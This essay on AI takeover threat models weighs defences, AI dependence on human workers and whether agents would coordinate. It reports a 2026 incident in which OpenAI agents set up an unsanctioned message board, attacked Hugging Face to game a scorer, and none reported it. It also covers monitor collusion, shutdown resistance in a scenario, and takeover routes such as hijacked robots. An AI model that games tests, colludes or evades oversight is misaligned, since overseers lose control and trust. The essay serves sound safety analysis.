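Buterin puts the combined reduction in transmission at perhaps 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. A twentyfold reduction would bring that below one, so outbreaks would die out, but after a tenfold reduction each case would still cause 1.2 to 1.8 more, and measles would keep spreading.

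Multiplying the gains is also valid only if the three measures work independently and nobody has designed the disease to get round them. In *AI 2027* the infection spreads quietly until a chemical spray triggers it, so people would have no symptoms to prompt them to stay at home. The threefold gain from quarantine would depend entirely on sensors that could recognise an unknown virus. Buterin proposes sensors that read the genetic sequence of new viruses in the environment, which is a reasonable answer if people have installed enough of them.

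His defences don't have to save everyone to deter an attack. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a good chance of partial failure. Agent-5, for example, waits for years to avoid a risky coup. If such an AI would attack only with at least a 95% chance of success, lowering its chances from 99% to 90% would deter it. But the AI could wait longer, as the AIs do in Greenblatt's story, where humans give them everything they need.

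Buterin expects defenders to eventually have the advantage in cybersecurity. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker would find many flaws, but once everyone has a good one, developers can use it to remove flaws before they release their software. He thinks bugs will survive in unimportant programs, and in programs where it is hard to specify what people want, but not in the core of systems that keep people alive. His trend line for falling bug rates is weak evidence because it comes from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile. He argues more convincingly that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code, superintelligence would be much less impressive than *AI 2027* supposes.

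Buterin proposes that people guard against persuasion by using their own AIs, running on their own devices, to check what they read and hear. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already does a simple version of this. It would be very hard to give everyone such an AI within a few years, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

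All of this depends on three conditions that Buterin states himself. Local authorities must run physical security and must not be controlled by a single AI. The leading AI must be unable to disable every country's defences at once. It must also be unable to convince people that they don't need defences. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether all governments buy their security from the same supplier.

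### Who builds the defences, and when

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that the scenario's race ending has no friendly second-strongest AI. In that ending, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, the leading companies buy, join or squash their competitors, and the Chinese AIs are misaligned too. He thinks even a trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind, and that making an AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind. Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that if the best AIs all belong to one coalition, people will be asking that coalition to design the filters and sensors, and it can supply bad ones.

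Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress Alexander used for his stories, is more hopeful. He suggests that people could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI left out an excellent idea on the experts' list, its developers would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubts that they would become suspicious. He says experts could list many reforms that would limit OpenAI's power and that OpenAI isn't pursuing, but most people don't treat this as proof of bad intentions. He grants that this would change if everyone at the company already distrusted the AI.

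In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies with an argument that doesn't assume a conspiracy. He argues that people rarely build defences against a new danger in advance, and often don't build them even after the first disaster. As an example, he asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Buterin's argument therefore depends on people having a strong AI they can trust, early enough to build what it recommends. Kokotajlo agrees that slower progress would leave more time to build it. Davidson adds that large physical projects take years, including the ones an AI would need for a takeover, so a six-month lead might matter less than Kokotajlo thinks.

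Most of this exchange is about superintelligence, and moderately superhuman AI would change the position of both sides. The attackers could not count on designing a perfect disease or breaking into every network at once, and they would find it harder to hide what they had done. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggests in the discussion that a superintelligence could probably manage to hide the methods people could use to test an AI's loyalty, but that having to hide them might seriously constrain AIs that are only somewhat superhuman.

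With only moderately superhuman AI, defenders would not have the advanced medicine that makes Buterin's case so striking. Somebody would still have to fit filters and sensors in millions of buildings, and an AI only slightly better than an engineer can't do that in a month. The outcome of a biological attack would therefore depend mostly on what people had installed before it began, which makes Yudkowsky's objection more serious. Defenders could catch up faster in cybersecurity, because a software update can reach millions of machines in a day.

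### Barak's case for the defence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a fuller case on cybersecurity in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He thinks AI will probably end up helping defenders more than attackers, because much of today's insecurity comes from a lack of effort. Companies earn money from new features, while other people often bear the harm from security flaws. Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update or watch their networks all night, and employees fall for fraudulent messages.

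Cheap AI labour would help with all of these problems. A small charity could have its own security team working around the clock, and programmers would no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features. Barak cites TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program, as an example of what patience can achieve. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and the program is now nearly free of them. AIs can also fall for tricks, but not always the same ones as people, so the two together may be harder to fool.

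Attackers and defenders can both use AI's skill at finding software flaws. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes how the AI company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months of 2025 and topped the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report flaws so that companies can fix them. An attacker could have used the same list to break in. The advantage goes to whoever acts on the flaws first, and Barak accepts that attackers may be ahead in the short run because they tend to adopt new tools earlier.

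The short run matters a great deal because a takeover by moderately superhuman AI would have to happen then. Barak and Buterin both describe where cybersecurity may settle once good tools are everywhere, but an attack could come years earlier, while a hospital or an electricity company still runs old software that nobody has checked.

Barak is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it without detection, so information alone is not enough. But the materials for a biological weapon may be easier to get than those for a nuclear one. He recommends early detection, rapid vaccines and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and thinks restrictions on what AI models will answer can mainly allow time to build these defences. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defenders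 have to obey the law and protect everything that matters, while a hostile AI can break the law and may need only one decisive success, so any weak area is a reason to worry.

### Which side the computers are on

Barak also argues more generally that a much more intelligent player could predict an opponent's strategy and find moves that the opponent doesn't know exist, whereas in ordinary game theory both players know all the available moves. If more computing power produces more intelligence, people can gain this advantage by making sure that responsible users have far more computing power than attackers and use it wisely.

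The defenders' advantage in computing power is a strong reply to scenarios in which AIs attack from outside. If escaped AIs controlled 1% as much computing power as the company they left, then for every copy searching for a way into a network, the company could run a hundred equally good copies to look for the same weakness and repair it. Governments and other companies could add their own. The escaped AIs might still do a lot of damage, but they would have little chance of overpowering everyone unless they got far more chips.

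Barak's argument is mainly about human attackers, and it is much weaker against an AI that already works for the defenders. Agent-4, for example, runs on OpenBrain's own chips, so every new data centre OpenBrain builds to stay ahead of its enemies also makes Agent-4 stronger. If the defenders' AIs share the attackers' goals, a hundredfold advantage in computing power helps the attackers.

Barak's argument therefore holds only if the AIs on the responsible side are mostly loyal, or at least not secretly working together. He thinks this is true of current models but can't rule out that it will change. He considers national security and the training of an AI's own successor the riskiest uses of AI, because they happen in closed environments, without the millions of public users who might notice mistakes. AI companies do that training in their own data centres, which would also give defenders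 much of their advantage in computing power.

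## Could the AIs manage without human workers?

Data centres need human workers to keep them running, whichever side their AIs are on. AIs that defeated humanity before they could replace those workers might lose their electricity a few weeks later.

In a January 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes when this problem would disappear. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To survive, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would also have to deal with shortages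 of raw materials, pollution from their factories and dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

To be self-sufficient, AIs would need access to robots and other physical systems as well as the ability to run them. An AI might know how to run every power station in the world, but if people still did the physical work and few robots existed when they died, it might not be able to build more robots in time. Cotra expects the ability and the access to arrive close together, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, so they would predict a much longer gap.

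### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left:

- adequacy, when machines could first produce anything at all without people;
- parity, when removing the AIs would first reduce output more than removing the people would;
- supremacy, when removing the people would first increase output.

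She thinks no major sector has ever clearly reached adequacy. In farming, for example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers.

Suppose a chip industry makes 1,000 chips an hour with people and AIs working together. The AIs alone would make 50, and people alone would make 300. The industry has passed adequacy, because the AIs can make some chips without people. It has not reached parity, because losing the people would cut output by 95%, while losing the AIs would cut it by only 70%. (The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive.) The industry would reach parity if the AIs could make more than 300 chips an hour alone, and supremacy if they could make more alone than with people.

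An AI population that depended on this industry could still shrink. Suppose a fifth of its chips wear out every year, and the industry used to make enough chips each year to replace half of the original stock. At 5% of its former output, the industry could replace only 2.5% of that stock each year. The population would shrink until it had an eighth of its original chips, when annual losses would match production. More efficient software might compensate for a while, but AIs that had only just passed adequacy would struggle to fight survivors or recover from a natural disaster.

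Cotra applies the thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She uses "AI production" to mean everything from chip plants and their suppliers to power stations.

| Milestone | What it means | When Cotra expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | AIs alone could make some progress in AI research | Within a couple of years of 2026, if it has not already happened |
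| AI research parity | Losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people | Perhaps a couple of years after research adequacy |
| AI research supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Within a year of research parity |
| AI production adequacy | AIs and robots alone could keep some production going | After research supremacy, once there are enough robots and AI is in enough places |
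| AI production parity | Losing the AIs would cut production more than losing the people | As AIs and robots spread further |
| AI production supremacy | Production would rise without people | Last of the six |

Research could therefore pass all three thresholds by about 2031, while people still did much of the mining, building and repair. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain in roughly this position. In June 2027, losing its staff would cut the company's research speed by half, while losing its AIs would cut it by about 90%, so it has already passed research parity. Nobody in the story has yet built the robots needed to automate production.

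Cotra calls takeover "trivial" only once AIs reach production supremacy, well past the point where they could just barely survive on their own. At production supremacy, she expects every country to depend completely on an automated military and people to be worse than useless in any physical contest. But in the January post, she thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep control earlier, while still needing people for important physical tasks.

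It would also be hard to tell when AIs had passed adequacy. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it, so nobody would find out whether they could. The same problem applies to production, even for AIs planning to kill everyone, because they could not remove their human workers just to test whether they could manage without them. A cautious AI such as Agent-5 would probably wait until it was far past adequacy.

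### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036, and possible within five years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree by decades. Lee puts the chance of such a population within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

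Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the discussion, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots face harder problems. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal after a cut. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying.

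He also expects companies to find it cheaper to use specialised machines for 95–99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Production could then grow enormously while continuing to depend on people. Cotra replies that humanoid robots' software is probably worse than their hardware, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful.

The dispute matters most in chip plants, where workers know a great deal that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do this work because TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, is struggling to meet demand for AI chips. She adds that more capable AIs might also learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by reading and experimenting. Training on the job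 would give AIs the knowledge only if they cooperated with the workers first, perhaps for years. AIs that attacked early would have to rely on experimenting, without workers to consult, while their existing chips wore out.

### Robots and workers in 2026

Many robots already exist, but few could do this kind of work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production for Epoch AI.

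| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Main uses or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | About 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |
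| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years | Various, with a recent surge in military drones |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from very few robots and most current humanoids do little useful work. The nearest limit on production is the supply of precision gears that connect a robot's motors to its joints. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire output of these gears, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer if the robots had very dexterous hands.

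The supply of gears could grow. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited. They think that by the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Ten million a year would take about 20 of the largest car factories, 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

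In *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. That rate is above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible, and it comes two years earlier than their estimate. The estimates do not directly contradict each other, because a superintelligence directs the factories in *AI 2027*, while Denain and Rivière assume human managers and largely leave out robots that build more robots. But AIs only slightly better than human engineers would probably increase production on a timetable closer to Denain and Rivière's.

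The number of people the robots would have to replace is much less certain. Cotra says she doesn't know how many workers today's AI population depends on, but guesses tens of millions. She would like researchers to count the workers at each stage of the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. If the figure were 30 million and each robot replaced one person, factories making 10 million robots a year would need three years to replace all the workers, and factories making 3 million a year would need ten. It would take less time if the robots worked day and night, and more if they broke down often.

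### RAND's study of extinction

The research organisation RAND considered the same dependence in a May 2025 study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario could show AI to be a conclusive extinction threat.

They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out that engineered diseases would kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but an AI might combine several diseases and then hunt down isolated communities. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI managed to have them made secretly.

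Vermeer's team found that in each case an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its plans, and a way to keep going without people. Keeping going without people is especially difficult in an attack with diseases. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team expected the infrastructure that AI relies on to shut down once enough people had died. The AI would still have to reach the survivors, which would require either human helpers or generally capable robots. It would therefore have to be independent before the attack was over.

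*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND set too strict a test, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with people, and could hire them in the meantime.

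The objection is right about takeover, but the Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army, and it had soldiers and officials to run the country afterwards. An AI without an occupying force of its own could not expect the same result from the same number of deaths.

### Ways round the problem

AIs could wait for people to build the robots and put the AIs in charge of them. This requires little extra capability, but it requires a great deal of access and perhaps years of good behaviour. AIs could also seize robots that people had built for other purposes, which requires more hacking skill but less permission. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It describes a scenario in which hijacked drones and vehicles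 carry explosives to the oil tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads.

The robots that people make in the largest numbers, such as drones and robot vacuum cleaners, would be of limited use after a takeover. A drone can destroy a transformer, but it can't install a new one. AIs may therefore be able to use robots to fight years before they can manage without human workers. They could win the coup that Greenblatt describes with a robot army and still depend on human electricians. Vermeer and colleagues point out that human repairers might also be scarce if robots had already taken many of their jobs, which would make it harder for people to recover.

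The AIs could also use human workers, willing or coerced. Cotra suggests that people with no special training could wear cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. The AI would need to know thousands of jobs well enough to explain them, but would not need good robotic hands.

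Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers the AIs would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The number of workers determines how much of the world the AIs would have to control. A few thousand loyalists or prisoners could live in one guarded area, which would suit Greenblatt's independent industrial base. Controlling tens of millions of workers across every continent would require something closer to a world government.

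A stockpile of chips would reduce the need for chip plants, the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, about a third would still work after five years and a tenth after ten. The AIs would have those years to build robots and restart chip production. They would still need electricity, cooling and repairs from the first day, so a stockpile would help only AIs that could already maintain a small site. They would also need enough money, or enough control over a company, to buy far more chips than they were using, without anyone asking why.

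AIs could avoid most of these difficulties by ruling over people instead of killing them. They would need hardly any robots for maintenance, because electricians and miners would go on doing their jobs. But as long as the AIs depended on these workers, they would need enough political or military control to keep people from taking back power. Workers who could shut off the electricity would have a strong bargaining position, but only if they acted together. The AIs could replace a single engineer who walked out, and she would lose her salary or worse. Keeping control would be easier still if the workers never learned that anything had changed. Benjamin Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) describes people who gradually lose control because AI has shaped all the options they choose from, and who may experience this as a relief.

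### Which scenarios depend on independence

Moderately superhuman AIs almost certainly could not kill everyone in the next few years and then carry on alone, because they would still depend on human workers. Ånestrand's rogue copies could not do it, and neither could the winners of an early robot coup. AIs might still launch such an attack if they misjudged how well they could manage without people or did not care whether they survived, and the result would be a catastrophe without a takeover.

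Other scenarios could still happen, but later. The AIs in *AI 2027* wait for robots, and would wait longer if factories grew only as fast as Denain and Rivière expect. Greenblatt's escaped AI has to finish its industrial base before it attacks, and the companies in Production Web need people until robots can do all the work. Each extra year gives people more time to notice what is happening. Cotra adds that AIs attempting a takeover now would probably be trying to become more self-sufficient, which people could watch for. Clymer's U3 shortens the wait by using human labour in its bases, but it is probably far beyond the middle range of capability when it attacks.

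The AIs' dependence on human workers makes little difference if people stay alive and keep working. They do in the first part of *What failure looks like*, in a robot coup whose winners keep the existing workforce, and in the early years of the scenario where people give the AIs everything they need. People in these scenarios keep the power stations running because it is their job. They could use this dependence against the AIs only if enough of them understood what was happening and agreed to stop working before robots could replace them.

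## Would separate AI agents act together?

Human workers could use their power over the AIs only by acting together, and the AIs face a similar problem. An agent about as good as a human expert can do roughly as much harm alone as one dishonest expert. A takeover at this level of ability would require thousands of agents to turn against the people they work for at about the same time, without any of them warning anyone first.

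Suppose 1,000 agents know about a plot and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 1 in 23,000. If each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, that chance rises to 37%. But copies of one AI model don't decide independently. If training has left the model unwilling to inform on other AIs, a million copies might all stay silent. If the model informs readily, hardly any large plot could survive.

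### What copies have in common

Human plotters have to recruit people with different loyalties, debts and fears. Copies of a model come from the same training, so if training gave one copy a goal the developers didn't intend, the others probably have it too. A copy can also guess what the rest will do by considering what it would do. This would make it easier to solve the coordination problem that Singh found in military coups.

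Copies of an AI can have the same goal but want different outcomes. If every copy wants AIs to run the world, it doesn't matter to them which copy brings this about. If every copy wants a high score on its own task, they have little reason to take risks for one another, like students sitting the same exam. Copies also get different instructions. A company might use one copy as an accountant and another as an auditor, and the auditor may do the audit as instructed rather than collude with the accountant.

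### Barak's "bounded misalignment"

Boaz Barak thinks an AI auditor would do the audit, at least for now. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he accepts that current models lie, disobey instructions and cheat, but argues that their failures stay close to the task. A model told to do X may do a narrow version of X that nobody wanted, or break obvious rules to finish, but it doesn't pretend to do X while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment".

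If he is right, people can use one copy of a model to check another. For example, the first copy could write a program and the second could report anything wrong with the first one's work. Either may fail, but they won't collude, because neither has goals beyond its instructions. People can also use a monitor as strong as the agent and give it more time to think, whereas OpenBrain uses only older, weaker monitors when it suspects its best AI.

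They can also add more monitors. Suppose one monitor catches 70% of an agent's bad actions. Five monitors that make their mistakes independently would together miss only about 0.2%. But if there is a 10% chance that all five are on the agent's side, they will miss at least 10%, and adding another hundred won't lower that minimum.

Barak's evidence is that today's models can already carry out long plans and still don't seem to scheme. He cites an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that its summary ran to 125 pages. He can't rule out that scheming will appear in stronger models, and he expects tests for it to become harder as models get better at understanding their situation. He also warns that bounded misalignment could do great harm once AIs help build their successors. Small faults would then either shrink or grow from one generation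 to the next, because it would take a remarkable coincidence for them to stay the same.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments on the essay that we can learn little about whether an AI is working against people from how closely a failure relates to the task. He gave two counterexamples. An AI told to maximise profits might disempower its creators to make more money, which would be a failure closely related to the task. Another AI might care only about reward and not at all about the task, yet do exactly as it was told because that was the best way to get the reward.

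Kokotajlo asks instead whether the AI is plotting against anyone. He thinks this can happen whenever an AI's goals differ even slightly from its users' goals, it has a chance to gain by acting against those users, and no trained habit, such as honesty, stops it. Such differences in goals are already common. Opportunities are rare because today's agents are weak and mostly have short tasks, but he expects more opportunities as agents run for longer and manage more. By his definition, an AI that falsely claims to have finished a job, notices the error and makes excuses is already plotting in a small way.

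He doesn't find these small cases alarming. He supposes many OpenAI employees have at some point done something that helped their careers but hurt the company, and the company survives because none of them gets the chance to gain much at its expense. But if OpenAI were about to copy one employee's mind and put the copies in charge of all its research, a single remark of that kind would probably rule that person out.

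Barak answered that he cares about his own definition because it is relevant to whether monitoring works. He said that as a professor he wouldn't ask one twin to supervise the other's exam, yet AI companies routinely use one copy of a model to supervise another. He said this works because each copy basically does its assigned job. Another commenter pointed out that METR had reported cases in which an agent told another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Barak replied that monitors can catch such cases because collusion isn't widespread.

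He said two developments would undermine his argument. Models might begin to act in ways that only a persistent goal could explain, and that goal would be the same whether they were working as agents or as monitors. Or companies might replace many agents that have limited information with one entity that knows everything and talks to everyone, which he thinks would be a mistake.

Kokotajlo and Barak mostly agree about the present. Kokotajlo's profit-maximiser is a good objection to Barak's definition, but it doesn't show that a monitor with a different task would help the profit-maximiser. The monitor would help only if it gained something from the plot or cared about the other AI.

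### The attack on Hugging Face

Barak's essay is dated 13 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was shutting intruders out of its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, and OpenAI then discovered that the intruders were its own agents.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, on loan from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

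OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a practice target by using a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that between 30% and 40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way, and agents stuck on those targets started to look for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help on a shared service that the agents used to install software. Three hours later, 53 agents had exchanged more than a thousand messages there.

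By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most joined within hours on 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read private files on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

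The agents could organise themselves well. One long-running agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work it had started. Agents set up mailboxes, specialised in different parts of the attack and let one another veto risky actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They often understood one another from a few cryptic words. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

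They also organised themselves badly. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Others overwrote their colleagues' work. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, and they could have got full marks by handing those answers in. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them, and the whole effort rested on that mistake. This suggests that hundreds of experts who all think alike can share an error as easily as a discovery.

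The attack faded after a large group of agents stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All eleven agents they identified as the main coordinators had stopped by then. A hostile group that depended on so few coordinators would be easier to disrupt than its size suggests.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and list every motive it could find. The researchers did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

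| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

This fits Barak's description fairly well. The agents did something outrageous in order to pass a test. Nothing in the findings suggests they wanted power for its own sake or had plans for what would happen after the test. They seldom thought about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. Many knew the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering.

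Barak's description fits less well with what the agents did for one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that could only help the rest. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to nothing anyway. Another promised to take a similar risk, tried to put it off for two hours, and then seems to have kept its word under pressure. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents leaving the experiments to others and waiting for the results, as an agent that cared only about its own score would have done.

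The sacrifices were often small, however, because many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, or had little budget left. The agent that invented one of the riskiest experiments was in a better position when its own turn came. It estimated the danger to its score, decided the benefit was too small, and called the experiment off a few minutes before it finished.

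The agents' failure to report is a bigger problem for Barak's argument than their generosity. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one, and a few reported their concerns to the other agents on the message board instead. Still, zero reports from 1,300 agents is statistically compatible with a true reporting rate of about 1 in 430. If 10,000 agents behaved independently at that rate, about 23 would report a plot.

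Someone would also have had to act on a report. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, staff traced a security tool's alarm to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI fixed what it took to be the underlying weakness, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The staff who handled incidents had not understood how much the communication between agents mattered.

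### How far the incident generalises

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training took place while an earlier unsanctioned message board was in use. OpenAI may therefore have taught the agents, partly by accident, to join a group readily, and other models may be much less ready to do so.

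The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, so a second model also took part. On 19 July, copies of a third model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of one of OpenAI's systems. These copies had made no agreement with anyone, which suggests that AIs running at different times might help one another without being in contact.

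OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT. But the test does not measure willingness to collude, and a hundredfold reduction would still leave many attempts if a company ran millions of agents.

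The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents at about the level of skilled hackers can form a large group quickly, without a leader or a prior plan. It is weak evidence that they share long-term goals, because they all faced the same obstacle, the scorer, and cooperating helped them all get past it. For a takeover, they would have to keep cooperating when their tasks no longer gave them a reason to, and probably when they would be rewarded for betraying the group.

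A less comforting reading is that, in Kokotajlo's terms, the agents' goals differed only slightly from OpenAI's, yet an opportunity was enough for hundreds of them to break the rules. If people gave AI agents long, difficult and sometimes impossible assignments throughout an economy, many of them might face the same obstacle, which in some cases would be human oversight. They could start removing it together without a shared vision of the future, but they would need one, or something like it, to agree on what to do afterwards.

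### One copy investigating another

The attack did not directly test Barak's claim about monitors, because none of the agents had instructions to monitor the others. The investigation came closer, because it used copies of one of the models involved in the attack to report on it. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, with many running to millions of words or word fragments, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search them.

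It mostly did. The copies found the evidence that the published account relies on, including evidence against other copies of the same model, and the researchers did not catch them lying. Barak would expect this of an AI whose assigned job is to report.

But the copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description. The copy that summarised this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the researchers had a second copy review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the agent had received approval from the message board.

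Wijk and colleagues don't claim that this was deliberate, and they say they might not have noticed if it had been. Ordinary sympathy or carelessness would explain it just as well. Either would still weaken Barak's calculation, which assumes that monitors make different mistakes. If five monitors are all inclined to excuse the same behaviour, they will catch little more of it than one would.

### AIs from different companies

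The AIs in the attack were all OpenAI's. A world takeover would also have to deal with AIs built by other companies, which have had different training and may have different goals. The AIs in Scott Alexander's 2023 stories may divide into factions along these lines, and some factions may want people as allies. A weaker faction might gain more by exposing a stronger one's plans than by joining it.

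*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, explores this possibility. It makes two main changes to the earlier story. OpenBrain now has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 no longer submits when people try to shut it down. The scenario also assumes that giving AIs the intended goals is slightly easier, that the American government responds more competently, and that AIs are better at manipulating people. It keeps the 2027 dates to make comparison easier, not as a forecast.

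Competition causes harm early on, when NeuroMorph rushes out a model that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, knowing the risk, and four patients die. The company raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train Elara-3, which turns out to be loyal.

Agent-4 is disloyal and expects OpenBrain to discover this. If it escaped alone, it would have few computers and no allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. Deep-1, the AI that effectively runs the Chinese company DeepCent, is also misaligned, and the two agree to work together. They combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one organisation, in something like a corporate merger. Each would prefer to cooperate for a while and then betray the other, but neither can seize power alone, so the partnership holds. Deep-1 soon becomes the stronger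 Deep-2.

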